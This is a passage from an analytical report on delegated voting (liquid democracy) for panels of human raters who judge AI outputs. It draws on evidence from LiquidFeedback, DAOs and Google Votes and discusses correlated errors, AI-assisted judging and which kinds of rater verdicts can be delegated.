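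Suppose four people need three votes to pass a decision. Dev, one of the four, is the final delegate for all of them, whether the other three delegate to him directly or through a chain.

| | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain from Ana to Ben to Chloe to Dev | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Everyone delegates directly to Dev | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Dev holds four votes either way but has half as much power in the chain, where he needs both Ben and Chloe to reach three votes. With direct delegations, he can lose any one supporter and still have three. Ana has no power in the chain because the three people after her already have enough votes.

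Zhang and Grossi also simulated voters who wanted both accurate decisions and power for themselves. Power was more equal when voters had fewer connections. It was also more equal when they cared more about power, perhaps because they were then reluctant to delegate their votes.

The index is hard to compute for large groups because it depends on every possible combination of members, and 40 people form about a trillion. In a different paper with the same main title, *Power in Liquid Democracy*, Grossi, Nitsche and colleagues (2026) propose a simpler measure for systems like LiquidFeedback, where a delegation lapses whenever the person who made it votes. They assume that each person relies on their delegation with probability *p* and otherwise votes. A person's power is then the expected number of votes that reach them.

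Dev's expected weight at the end of the chain is 1 + *p* + *p*² + *p*³, because Ana's vote reaches him only if she, Ben and Chloe all decline to judge. If *p* is 0.5, his expected weight is 1.9 votes. If all three delegated to him directly, it would be 1 + 3*p*, or 2.5. Grossi and colleagues prove that expected weight matches an existing measure of importance in networks, Random Walk Decay, which computers can calculate efficiently.

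A single chain of any length adds at most *p*/(1 − *p*) votes to the expected weight of the person at its end, which is one vote if *p* is 0.5 and nine if *p* is 0.9. The paper concludes that passing votes on limits power instead of letting it build up without restraint. That holds for long, unbranched chains, but if 1,000 people delegate directly to one expert and *p* is 0.5, the expert can still expect 501 votes. The limit is also weak when *p* is close to 1, as it would be for raters who routinely delegated every chemistry item.

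### The German Pirate Party

*Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (Kling, Kunegis and colleagues, 2015) examines the German Pirate Party's use of LiquidFeedback from August 2010 to November 2013. The party used the program to find out what its members thought, for example when drafting its platform. The records cover 13,836 registered users, 499,009 votes on 6,517 proposals and 14,964 delegations. Members could delegate all their votes, those in one of 22 subject areas, or the vote on a single issue.

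Most voters had no delegations, while a few "super-voters" had many. Only 38 people ever voted with more than 100. Kling and colleagues fitted a power law with an exponent of 1.38 to the voting weights, which means that a weight ten times as large was roughly 24 times as rare. Delegations also became more unequally distributed among members over time. Members became less likely to delegate to each other in different subject areas, and more of the delegations went to super-voters who did not delegate back. The party debated whether super-voters were democratic, and many members stopped using the system.

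Delegates were more active than the members who delegated. The median member who received delegations had voted 64 times, compared with 42 for the median member who delegated. Active members may have known more, or they may just have been easier to notice. Shared opinions were not the main reason members chose their delegates. Before delegating, members had voted the same way as their future delegate 61 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for two members picked at random.

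Kling and colleagues compared two kinds of power to see how super-voters used their weight. A voter had potential power over a proposal if their votes could have decided it, and exercised power if the result would have been different without their votes. Potential power rose roughly in proportion to weight, but exercised power rose much more slowly and averaged about a third of potential power. Members with many delegations sided with the majority more often than ordinary members and approved more proposals. A fitted curve puts the approval rate at 69 percent for someone with one vote and 76 percent for someone with 100.

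Kling and colleagues conclude that super-voters used their power wisely and made the system more stable. They suggest, without testing it, that super-voters felt social pressure not to defeat a proposal single-handedly, and they warn that this restraint might not last. *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy* (2018) adds that responsible behavior by super-voters is no argument against spreading power more evenly.

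Removing all delegated votes would have left 84.9 percent of results unchanged. If that figure covers all 6,517 proposals, delegation changed the results of about 980. The calculation drops the delegators' votes altogether, so it compares delegation with abstention and can't show what would have happened if those members had voted for themselves.

Restraint by final delegates would have both a benefit and a drawback on a rating panel. If a final delegate always sides with the majority of those who judge directly, delegation never changes a verdict, so it can't make the panel more accurate. An expert improves accuracy only by overruling the others when they are wrong. Nobody can say whether the 15 percent of results that delegation changed in the Pirate Party were improvements, because policy proposals have no set of correct answers to compare them against.

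The records also allowed a rare test of the power indices, and the Banzhaf index understated how often super-voters could decide a result. Members approved about 71 percent of proposals on average, and proposals typically needed a two-thirds majority, so many votes ended near the threshold. Kling and colleagues cut the squared prediction error from 1.32 to 0.63 by assuming that members shared a tendency to approve a given proposal. The Banzhaf index could also be misleading for a rating panel that usually accepts answers.

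### Blockchain organisations

A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) carries out its members' decisions using software on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. Many DAOs run financial services such as lending or currency exchange. Members usually get one vote for each token they own, and they can buy more tokens.

Hall and Miyazaki (2024), in *What Happens When Anyone Can Be Your Representative?*, analysed over 250,000 voters and 1,700 proposals in 18 DAOs. On average, holders delegated 17 percent of voting tokens, and a disproportionate share went to the most popular delegates. Smaller holders were more likely to delegate. Creating an online hub where members could find delegates substantially increased delegation and voting.

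Delegates who voted regularly received more tokens, which Hall and Miyazaki take as a sign that people made somewhat informed choices. Holding more tokens could also lead delegates to vote more, since someone with many votes has more reason to use them. But Hall reports in *What happens when anyone can be your representative?* that delegates took part in only 33 percent of votes on average, so giving a vote to a delegate often amounted to abstaining.

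Hall advises the research team of a16z crypto, which published that summary and is part of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in blockchain projects. The summary recommends more delegation hubs and rewards for delegating, and Hall's advisory role is a reason to treat that advice with some caution. The findings are not especially flattering to the industry.

*Systematizing DAO Governance* (Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues, 2026) recorded who held the delegated votes in 52 DAOs on 5 October 2026.

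| Measure | Median DAO | Nine-rater panel |
|---|---|---|
| Largest share of the weight | 42% | 44% |
| Fewest delegates who control half the votes | 2 | 2 |
| Effective number of raters | About 4 | 3.5 |

The DAOs' median sum of squared shares is 0.252, and its inverse gives an effective number of about four. A typical DAO is therefore about as concentrated as a panel of nine people on which Dev nearly decides alone. The effective number ranged from one in the most concentrated DAO to about 42 in the least concentrated.

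These percentages are shares of delegated votes, and most tokens are not delegated. *Who to regulate?*, a European Central Bank working paper by Born, Gati and colleagues, gives both figures for three DAOs in 2022 and 2023.

| DAO | Tokens delegated | Top voters counted | Their share of delegated votes | Their share of all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ampleforth | 5% | 20 | 96% | 4.8% |
| MakerDAO | 14.8% | 10 | 66% | 9.8% |
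| Uniswap | 27.3% | 18 | 52% | 14.3% |

Ampleforth looks the most concentrated by one measure and the least by the other. Hall prefers the second measure and attributes the large influence of top delegates mostly to tokens that nobody votes. But only the tokens that are voted decide the outcome. If a quarter of all tokens are voted, a delegate with 10 percent of all tokens casts 40 percent of the votes.

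### Delegated votes and owned tokens

A delegate in a DAO can hold a large share of the votes because many people trust them or because one person with many tokens does. Suppose one member owns 40 tokens and delegates their votes to someone who owns none, while 60 other members own one token each. The delegate has 40 percent of the votes. If everyone had one vote, the same delegation would give the delegate two votes out of 62, or about 3 percent.

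*Analyzing Voting Power in Decentralized Governance* (Fritsch, Müller and Wattenhofer, 2022) separated the two cases in three DAOs by defining a community delegate as one for whom no single holder supplies half or more of the votes. Community delegates controlled about 60 percent of the delegated votes in the Ethereum Name Service (ENS), but less than 10 percent in Compound and Uniswap. Many of the other delegates may be token holders using a second account, because these systems require people to delegate tokens before anyone can vote with them.

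Born and colleagues report another sign that ownership matters. Ampleforth's top voter in December 2022 had only two delegators and was the ninth-largest token holder. Uniswap's top voter, Andreessen Horowitz, had 100 delegators.

Token ownership in these DAOs was so unequal that delegation made voting power slightly more equal. Fritsch and colleagues measured this with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1 for maximum inequality. In ENS it was 0.977 among token holders and 0.908 among delegates. Raters would start with one vote each and a coefficient of zero, so delegation could only make their weights less equal. ENS is probably the closest of the three to a rating panel, and even there 18 of 11,597 delegates held more than half the delegated votes.

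None of these three DAOs allowed delegates to pass votes on, so they provide no evidence about chains. As in the Pirate Party, large delegates seldom imposed their will. One Compound delegate could have changed the outcome of five of the nine proposals they voted on. But Fritsch and colleagues found that the largest delegates, who together held at least 90 percent of the votes, disagreed as a group with the other delegates on only 6 of Compound's 84 proposals.

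The counts may also understate concentration, because one person can control several accounts. *Is There Wisdom Among the DAO Crowd?* points out that delegates can use extra accounts to hide conflicts of interest and have no legal duty to serve the people who chose them. An employer that knows its raters by name would have less trouble with hidden accounts.

Strnad suggests that some DAOs do have a standard of correctness, which is that the right decision is the one that maximises the token's market price. By that standard, there is little evidence that concentration does harm or good. Madhwal and colleagues found no reliable relationship between concentration and average returns in 43 DAOs, but the test is weak because they measured concentration in October 2026 and returns from as far back as 2021.

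### Google Votes

*Google Votes* (Hardt and Lopes, 2015) describes a voting system that Google's employees used from 2012 to 2015, mostly to choose food. About 15,000 people cast 87,000 votes, 3.6 percent of which were delegated. Employees could delegate by topic, pass on votes delegated to them, and see how everyone else in the company had voted. One vegan employee advertised his expertise before a snack fair and received 14 delegations.

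Hardt and Lopes don't report how the delegated votes were divided among delegates, so their results can't be used to measure concentration. The trial does show that employees of a large company may hardly use delegation when it is new to them and the stakes are low.

### From members to raters

Delegation was much less common in these systems than among the acquaintances whom Berinsky and colleagues studied, who delegated in 46 percent of cases. The figures are not directly comparable, since one counts tokens, another votes and the third choices. Members of a party or a DAO can also ignore a proposal. In the median DAO that Madhwal and colleagues studied, the votes cast on recent proposals came to about 4 percent of all tokens. Participants in the experiment, by contrast, had to answer or delegate, and paid raters would probably face a similar choice. If delegating takes a second and judging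 takes ten minutes, raters paid by the item would have a strong reason to delegate. The rates of 17 percent and 3.6 percent therefore probably underestimate how much a rating panel would delegate, although no one has measured this.

Low turnout also causes some of the concentration in DAOs. A company could avoid that part by requiring final delegates to judge every item they receive, but popular people would still attract more delegations. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) argues that delegates who gain early support or are highly visible attract further votes whether or not their views match the community's. Hall advises delegation hubs not to sort delegates by the votes they already hold, because that order encourages clumping. The same advice would apply to a staff directory on a rating platform. Simulations comparing public and sealed delegations test the effect of visibility more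 directly.

Making votes visible may also restrain delegates. Pirate Party members and Google employees could look up how a delegate had voted and take back their own vote at any time, and Kling and colleagues think this helps to explain why super-voters behaved responsibly. A rater who delegates an item may never see the verdict, or may be unable to tell whether it was right. The threat of losing votes would then do little to restrain a careless delegate.

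We cannot tell from the records whether delegation made decisions more accurate. The closest thing to a test was a true-or-false trivia quiz that a team ran on Google Votes, but Hardt and Lopes give no scores. None of these systems recorded how delegators would have voted on the questions they delegated. A company could collect that information by asking raters to judge a random sample of the items they had delegated, as Berinsky and colleagues did at the end of their sessions. On items with known answers, it could then measure the gain in accuracy directly.

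## Errors that raters share

Most theorems on voting and delegation assume independent errors because they rely on mistakes cancelling out. Condorcet's result works because few items get many wrong votes. Optimal weighting multiplies the raters' odds of being right, so it counts the same evidence twice if two raters rely on it. The calculation that gave 3.5 effective raters for a panel with weights of 4, 2, 1, 1 and 1 also assumed independence.

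A shared error is a mistake that several raters make for the same reason. If a company's instructions favour detailed answers, all its raters may overrate a long but wrong answer. Raters who learned from the same worked examples may misread the same kind of proof. A fluent false answer can fool many raters who have never met. Raters may also use the same AI assistant, as in the experiments in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), where people rating factual accuracy had the same fact-checking tool.

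### The effective number with correlated errors

Suppose that raters are equally competent and that every pair of raters has errors with correlation *r*, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the raters are always right or wrong together. As before, *sᵢ* is final delegate *i*'s share of the votes. Let *S* be the sum of the squared shares and *v* the variance of a single judgment. The share of votes that are correct then has

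variance = *v* · *S* + *r* · *v* · (sum of *sᵢsⱼ* over all *i* ≠ *j*).

The shares add up to one, so the products *sᵢsⱼ* over all combinations, including each delegate with themselves, also add up to one. Removing the squares leaves 1 − *S*, and the variance becomes *v* · (*r* + (1 − *r*)*S*). For *N* independent raters with one vote each it would be *v*/*N*, so

effective number = 1 / (*r* + (1 − *r*)*S*).

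| Correlation | 100 raters with one vote each | 10 final delegates with ten votes each | Limit for any panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | None |
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 4.8 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.5 |

When errors are independent, moving from 100 raters to 10 final delegates reduces the effective number of raters by nine-tenths. When the correlation is 0.1, the reduction is about four-tenths, and when it is 0.4, the reduction is small because the effective number is already low. Concentration therefore does less harm when raters already share their errors. But delegation can't restore the lost diversity, because *S* is already at its lowest under direct voting and the limit of 1/*r* applies however the votes are divided. Raising that limit requires judges whose errors are less correlated.

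*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applies the equal-weight case of this formula, which comes from survey sampling, to panels of AI judges. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence follows from another, on items that 100 people had already labelled. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

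Kohli also estimates that ten human annotators are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones on these tasks. That implies a correlation of 0.08 to 0.16, so the table's row for 0.1 is realistic for people. The true correlation could be higher, because Kohli drew the human labels from the pooled answers of 100 people and scored them against the majority of the same 100. A mistake that most of them made would have counted as correct.

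Other measurements of AI judges also show few effective votes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges counted as 3.5 effective votes, and differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not explain the shared errors. *RoPoLL* (2026) reports correlations of 0.49 to 0.71 between AI judges, which limit the number of effective judges to two or fewer. If a company supplies several models instead of one, an AI assistant's advice is therefore probably not much more diverse.

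### Strnad's test for dependent judgments

Strnad proposes a way to test voting methods when judgments depend on one another. The test treats everything voters know as a list of independent pieces of information, each of which may reach one voter or thousands. The best verdict gives each piece its log-odds weight once, regardless of how many voters hold it. A voting method passes if voters can use it to reach that verdict.

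In Strnad's example, 3,000 voters each have a competence of 0.525 and one expert has a competence of 0.731. If everyone judges independently, the optimal weight is 0.1 for each voter and 1 for the expert. But if the 3,000 voters have all read the same internet post and know nothing else, they always vote alike, and their combined optimal weight is 0.1.

| | 3,000 independent judgments | 3,000 identical judgments |
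|---|---|---|
| Everyone votes, with weights that assume independence | 99.7% | 52.5% |
| Everyone votes, with weights that allow for dependence | 99.7% | 73.1% |
| Everyone delegates to the expert | 73.1% | 73.1% |

Delegating to the expert loses about 27 percentage points if the 3,000 voters judge independently, but gains about 21 if they all repeat one source. Even eleven voters with identical judgments are enough to outvote the expert under the unadjusted weights.

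If the 3,000 delegate to one of their own number, the imbalance remains, because the internet post still determines 3,000 votes. Partial abstention can correct the imbalance directly, because each of the 3,000 can cast 1/3,000 of their vote. Strnad proves that this approach reaches the best possible verdict when voters know how many others hold each piece of information, but concedes that this is a strong assumption. A company that supplied an AI assistant would know how many raters had opened it, but not how much each had relied on it.

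### An AI's answer as a common source

In *Confirmation bias* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues studied people judging AI answers that they could not easily check. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. The questions each had two possible answers and covered medicine, two areas of law and Lojban, an invented language. The researchers told participants that the AI was usually but not always right. It was right on three-quarters of the questions.

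In the first study, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each, then discussed each one with a GPT-3.5 model and answered again. The average probability they gave to the AI's preferred answer rose from 53 to 81 percent. Their accuracy rose from 55 to 71 percent, but they would have scored 75 percent by always accepting the AI's answer. Half of them had first read AI-written arguments for both sides. Reading these made no significant difference to overall accuracy, although in an exploratory analysis it helped on questions the AI got wrong.

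Participants in the second study had much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers judged 48 questions each. They read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. Those with the list were right 73 percent of the time and those without it 74 percent, an insignificant difference. Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. The same was true of participants who could earn $15 for each correct answer.

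Another ten people did the same research without seeing any AI answers and were right 73 percent of the time. Two of them scored 90 and 88 percent, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, while two others scored 50 and 58 percent. The group is too small to show that the AI's answers held anyone back, but the results suggest that a few people can find good evidence for themselves.

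Recchia and colleagues do not report how strongly participants' errors were correlated, but the first study allows a rough estimate. Each participant faced one question that the AI had got wrong, and 72 of the 192 (37.5 percent) still answered it correctly. Their overall accuracy implies that they were right about 82 percent of the time when the AI was right. If only the AI's correctness linked their errors, the errors of two people judging the same question would have a correlation of about 0.18, and no panel of them, however large, could be worth more than five or six independent raters.

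The next table applies these rates to larger panels, assuming that raters' errors are independent once it is settled whether the AI is right.

| Final delegates, with equal weights | Accuracy if all errors were independent | Accuracy with errors linked through the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | Almost 100% | 75% |
| 11 | 93% | 79% |
| 1 | 71% | 71% |

Going from 101 judges to 11 lowers accuracy by about 7 percentage points when errors are independent, but raises it slightly when errors are linked, because the large panel almost always gives the AI's answer while a small one sometimes gives a different one by chance. The effective number falls from 5.3 to 3.9 in the same comparison, so it is a poor guide to accuracy when most raters are wrong about the same items.

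Kohli's nine AI judges provide a similar case. On one dataset, the best judge was right 84.2 percent of the time and the majority vote only 77.7 percent, so giving every vote to the best judge would have improved accuracy. But a company would have needed an answer key to know which judge was best. Weighting the judges by their past accuracy did not improve on the majority vote.

### Does AI assistance make errors more alike?

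Recchia and colleagues did not compare how correlated errors were with and without AI. Several annotation studies come closer to making that comparison, but most measure agreement, which can rise because more people make the same mistake or because more of them are right.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 people label the themes in quotations from community discussions, with five people per quotation. When annotators worked alone, a majority of the five chose 40 percent of the labels GPT-4 had proposed. When they could see its proposals, a majority chose between 81 and 87 percent. All five chose 8 percent of the labels without assistance and up to 38 percent with it. GPT-4's average score also rose from 0.47 to 0.79 out of 1 when the researchers scored it against the assisted labels instead of the unassisted ones. These labels are matters of interpretation,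 so the annotators may have been adopting reasonable suggestions, but they were no longer providing independent evidence of how good the suggestions were.

*Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025) found a smaller effect among people who labelled ambiguous videos. Those who saw the same AI suggestions scored 0.67 on an index of agreement with each other, compared with 0.62 for those who saw none. The two groups matched a reference built from all the annotators' labels almost equally well, at 0.64 and 0.63 respectively. Shared errors would raise agreement without improving the match, but this is weak evidence of them because the reference included the labels being tested.

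The best evidence on the other side comes from medicine. *Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which 576 medical novices diagnosed lung scans. In the first, the AI was right on 25 of 30 scans. The researchers compared the accuracy of simulated panels of three with the accuracy expected if errors were independent.

| AI assistance | Average individual accuracy | Accuracy of three-person panels | Panel accuracy if errors were independent |
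|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% |
| During training only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% |
| During diagnosis only | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% |

Assistance during diagnosis more than halved the gap, from 5.1 to 2.3 percentage points, while assistance during training slightly widened it. Novices also shared fewer errors when they had AI assistance during diagnosis. When an unaided novice misread a scan, about 47 of the other 83 in the group had misread it too, compared with about 27 if all scans had been equally hard. Among novices with AI assistance during diagnosis, the figures were 26 and 20. These counts imply correlations between novices' errors of roughly 0.36 without the AI and 0.09 with it.

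The novices apparently began with similar misconceptions, which the AI helped to correct. They also used it selectively, departing from its verdict 67 percent of the time when it was wrong and 23 percent when it was right. Participants in the confirmation-bias study had much less knowledge to rely on, since they were barely better than chance before consulting the AI. Raters who judge outputs too difficult for them to check are probably in a similar position. Their assistant may also make the same mistakes as the model that produced the output, whereas the diagnostic AI was assessing a scan it had not produced.

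### Random error and consistent bias

Averaging one person's judgments reduces errors that vary from item to item, but it does not reduce a consistent bias, which is an error in the same direction every time.

Suppose 100 raters score answers on a 100-point scale. One of them scores confident-sounding answers 10 points too high and also makes random errors with a standard deviation of 10 points. The other raters are unbiased. The next table shows how much this rater contributes to the error in the panel's average score.

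| Rater's share of the weight | Random error on one answer | Random error in the average of 100 answers | Bias in the average of 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 points | 0.01 points | 0.1 points |
| 40% | 4 points | 0.4 points | 4 points |

Suppose a delegate with 40 percent of the weight scores confident-sounding answers 10 points too high, and the other raters don't. The combined score for each of those answers is then 4 points too high. Collecting more answers makes the random error negligible but doesn't reduce this bias, and a model trained on the scores could learn to sound confident. If all 100 raters had the same bias, the combined score would be 10 points too high whoever held the votes. Delegation would reduce the bias only if votes moved to someone who didn't share it.

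Some raters seem more likely than others to leave existing errors in place. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), researchers planted false error marks in translations that raters were about to review. Raters removed most of the marks, but a minority often left them in. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that annotators with a favourable view of AI left more of its mistakes uncorrected than sceptical annotators did. The sceptics changed more labels that were already right, but they were more accurate overall.

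Raters who choose a delegate by overall accuracy could easily pick the wrong one. On the questions in the confirmation-bias study, someone who always accepted the AI's answer would be right 75 percent of the time, while the people who worked without it averaged 73 percent. But a majority vote among eleven people who always accepted the AI's answer would also be right only 75 percent of the time. If eleven people were each right 73 percent of the time and their errors were independent, their majority vote would be right 95 percent of the time, although people who search the same websites would probably do worse than that.

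Gilbert and colleagues showed that average competence can mislead voters when a public report affects some of them more than others. They propose a stricter rule, under which voters delegate only to people who do better than they do both when the report is accurate and when it is misleading. Many of the guarantees for independent errors then hold separately for accurate and misleading reports. Applied to raters, the rule would prevent anyone who researches questions independently from delegating to someone who just accepts the AI's answer. But it would also prevent delegation in the other direction, because the independent researcher does worse on questions the AI gets right.

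A looser version accepts a small loss in one case for a larger gain in the other, but it protects the panel's accuracy only if the votes also stay spread out. Both versions require voters to know who is better in each case, and Gilbert and colleagues leave open how voters would learn this. To learn this about raters, a company would have to test them on items where it already knew the AI was wrong.

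## Judgments that have no correct answer

A company can test raters only on items that have a known answer, and many of the items they judge have none. Suppose a patient with advanced cancer asks an AI model how long people with the disease usually live. Reply A gives the median survival time in its first sentence. Reply B starts with a question about how much the patient wants to know. A rater can look up whether the survival figure is right, but not whether Reply A is too blunt. Two oncologists who have read the same studies could disagree about that, because one cares more about candour and the other about avoiding distress.

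In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) recommends collecting separate judgments on qualities like these, because a rater's verdict can play three different roles.

### Extension, evidence and authority

In the extension role, raters apply the designers' preferences to cases that the designers have no time to judge. Coyne's main example is OpenAI's InstructGPT project. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they used 75 percent agreement with their own labels as a soft cutoff for choosing raters. Designers who disagree with a rater's verdict in this role have no reason to let it stand.

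In the evidence role, a verdict gives designers a reason to change their minds. The verdict may be about a fact, such as the survival figure, or about a community's views, such as whether most patients would find Reply A too blunt. In the authority role, raters settle the question because they represent the public. They form a "mini-legislature", and the designers have agreed to act on its decisions.

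Coyne doesn't discuss raters who pass on their votes. The following table is an inference from the three roles, with Ana as the rater.

| Role of Ana's verdict | May she pass it on? | To whom? | Who may revoke the delegation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | If the designers agree | Whoever best predicts the designers' choice | The designers |
| Evidence about a fact | Yes | Someone better informed | Ana, or a company with evidence that the delegate is less accurate |
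| Evidence about patients' views | Only if she is estimating other people's views | Someone who knows patients better | Ana, or a company with evidence that the delegate is less accurate |
| Authority | Only if the vote is her own and she doesn't hold it for the public | Anyone she trusts | Ana alone |

The third row depends on what the company asked for. If it recruited 100 patients to find out how many prefer Reply A, each patient's preference is the data, and delegating is like letting a neighbour fill in your survey. Suppose 60 prefer Reply A and 40 prefer Reply B. If 20 of the 40 delegate to a well-informed patient who prefers Reply A, the panel reports 80 percent support instead of 60.

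Authority is the hardest case. Coyne thinks a lone rater has no authority, and that raters can gain it only as a random or representative group whose role the designers accept. People are more willing to accept the authority of such a group than of one randomly chosen person. If a chain gives Dev a majority of the votes, one person is again making the decision. Raters whom a company selects to represent the public should therefore not delegate freely, much as a juror cannot give their vote to the foreman.

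Delegation is different when people vote on their own behalf, because a patient who lends her own vote takes nothing from anyone else. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, suggest that people affected by an AI system might delegate their right to give feedback, and that their delegates might delegate it again.

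Coyne also warns against "misattribution", in which a company describes verdicts as independent while keeping control of them. Delegation would give companies a new way to do this. If a platform recommended only delegates who agreed with the company's own labels, the company would be presenting its own preferences as the raters' verdicts.

### The case for a like-minded delegate

Green-Armytage argues that on a question of value, Ana can look for a colleague who shares her values and knows more about the issue. She can't look for the one who is most often right, because the question has no correct answer. He measures the result by "expressive loss", the squared distance between the vote that Ana or her delegate casts and the position she would take if she were fully informed. If she votes directly and misses that position by *e*, her expected loss is the average of *e*². If Ben votes in her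 place, it is the average of (*d* + *e*′)², where *d* is the difference between their positions and *e*′ is Ben's error. She should delegate if the second average is smaller.

The argument has five premises:

1. Ana has a position of her own but may fail to vote for it, perhaps because she doesn't know how patients react to blunt replies.
2. Ben makes smaller errors, and his values are close enough to hers that the difference doesn't cancel this advantage.
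3. Ana can tell that Ben meets this description.
4. Ben votes according to his own values.
5. If Ben delegates in turn, his choice also serves Ana.

The first premise limits the argument to questions where ignorance matters. If Ana already knows how patients react and simply values candour, her error is zero and nobody can cast her vote better than she can.

*The Convergence of Iterative Delegations in Liquid Democracy in a Social Network* (2019) describes a model that helps with the second premise. In it, one answer is correct for some voters and the opposite answer is correct for the rest. Suppose Ben shares Ana's outlook with probability *s* and votes in line with his own outlook with probability *q*. He casts the vote that is right for Ana with probability *sq* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *q*), which is 74 percent if *s* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.9. Ana should keep her vote if she would choose correctly,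 by her own standards, more than 74 percent of the time.

Evidence from the German Pirate Party only weakly supports the third premise. Members had agreed with their future delegates only somewhat more often than with random members, which gives little reason to think that people reliably find delegates who share their political views.

As for the fourth, *Political Representation in Liquid Democracy* argues that delegates can be trusted to follow their own convictions when they are self-motivated, share their voters' aims and were carefully chosen. According to the article, such people are likely to come forward because becoming a delegate is voluntary. Paid raters who receive votes they never asked for are less likely to meet these conditions.

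### Chains that drift

The fifth premise is the weakest because Green-Armytage claims only that further delegation reduces Ana's loss on average. Ana may still end up with a delegate whose values are far from hers, even if everyone in the chain chooses sensibly.

Suppose the raters score how direct a reply to the patient should be, from 0 to 10. If fully informed, Ana would give 3, Ben 4, Chloe 5 and Dev 6. Each person knows more than the one before, so their average squared errors are 4, 2.5, 1.2 and 0.1, and the errors have no consistent direction.

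| Rater | Expected loss from voting directly | Expected loss if the next person votes | Expected loss if Dev votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4.0 | 3.5 | 9.1 |
| Ben | 2.5 | 2.2 | 4.1 |
| Chloe | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Each rater gains by delegating if the next person then votes. But the raters keep passing the vote on until it reaches Dev. Ana's expected loss is then more than twice what it would have been if she had voted herself, and Ben is also worse off than if he had voted.

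Green-Armytage's claim holds if the differences in values are unrelated from one link to the next. If each step were equally likely to lead towards bluntness or gentleness, Ana's expected loss with Dev would be 3.1, lower than with Ben. Problems arise when values are correlated with knowledge. If people with more clinical experience also tend to prefer blunter replies, each delegation to someone more experienced tends to move the vote towards bluntness.

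Even without a consistent drift in values, each added link can make the final vote less likely to reflect the first rater's values. In the model with two outlooks, suppose each rater shares the next one's outlook with probability 0.8 and the final delegate still votes by their own outlook 90 percent of the time. The chance that the vote is right for Ana falls from 74 percent with one link to 64 percent with two and 59 percent with three.

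Green-Armytage defends free choice of delegates by arguing that nobody is better placed than voters to decide who represents them. This is a good reason to respect Ana's choice of Ben, but she didn't choose Dev.

Voters who notice where their votes end up may keep changing delegates. Brill and colleagues give an example with four voters on a scale from 0 to 1, each of whom votes in only some elections. A, at 0, would accept anyone as a delegate. C, at 0.1, accepts only people within 0.2 of that position, which rules out D, at 0.5. If C delegates to A, A does best by delegating to D. C's vote could then reach D through A, so C switches to B, who stands between A and C. A now prefers C to D and switches, after which C wants to return to A, and the cycle repeats without end.

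Brill and colleagues prove that a stable arrangement always exists if no vote can move more than once. The example without one may be unusual, since they found stable arrangements in all 20,000 cases they simulated in which acceptance was mutual. In a smaller set of simulations, stable delegations gave voters about 98 percent or more of their maximum possible satisfaction, compared with about 50 percent when nobody delegated. However, these voters knew one another's positions, and raters might not. Anyone who neither voted nor delegated also had no influence, whereas a company could require everyone to judge.

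### Taking a vote back

In *Delegations as Adaptive Representation Patterns*, Grossi and Nitsche (2025) distinguish two ways of taking back a delegation in LiquidFeedback. Members who have lost confidence in a delegate can recall the delegation. They can also act on a single issue themselves, and the software suspends the delegation for that activity alone. Ana could therefore delegate all questions of tone to Ben but judge the cancer replies herself. This helps only if she sees the replies, which she won't if she delegates to save the time of reading them.

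Ana would also need to know where her vote went. *Political Representation in Liquid Democracy* gives the original voter a right to see the whole chain but concedes that monitoring a long one takes a lot of effort. It concludes that voters will take more care in choosing their first delegate. That may protect Ana from a careless delegate, but not from a conscientious one who passes her vote to somebody with different values.

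Once a company has trained a model on Dev's verdict, revoking the delegation affects only later items, unless the company retrains the model.

The company can also end a delegation without Ana's consent by moving Dev to other work. It is entitled to do so if raters are there to extend its preferences, but if they have authority, this power amounts to a veto. Coyne compares raters with authority to an independent agency, which a government creates and then leaves to make its own decisions. Under a similar arrangement, the company couldn't remove a final delegate for reaching an unwelcome verdict.

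### Accuracy and concentration without an answer key

When a question has no correct answer, a panel's accuracy can still mean how closely its verdict matches what its members would choose if they were fully informed. Green-Armytage uses this standard, taking the median vote as the panel's decision. *Proxy Voting for Better Outcomes* (2016) uses a similar standard for elections in which only some people vote. The paper suggests that delegation should help because people with central opinions attract followers, while outliers lose voting weight.

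Suppose the three raters outside the chain on the panel of seven have positions of 2, 3 and 4. The median of all seven fully informed positions is 4. With the chain in place, Dev casts four votes for 6, so the panel's decision is 6. If Ana, Chloe and Dev had all delegated to Ben, he would also have had four votes, but the decision would have been 4. Concentration measures that depend on weights are the same in both cases, so they can't show whether a panel's decision reflects its members' values.

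A few delegates may be enough if they cover the range of opinion. In *Representative Proxy Voting*, Anshelevich, Fitzsimmons and colleagues (2020) study voters whose opinions lie along a line and who each delegate to the nearest proxy. They prove that a relatively small number of proxies can keep every voter's favourite option close to their proxy's favourite. The result assumes that people find the nearest proxy and that proxies vote themselves rather than delegate again, so it gives no assurance about chains.

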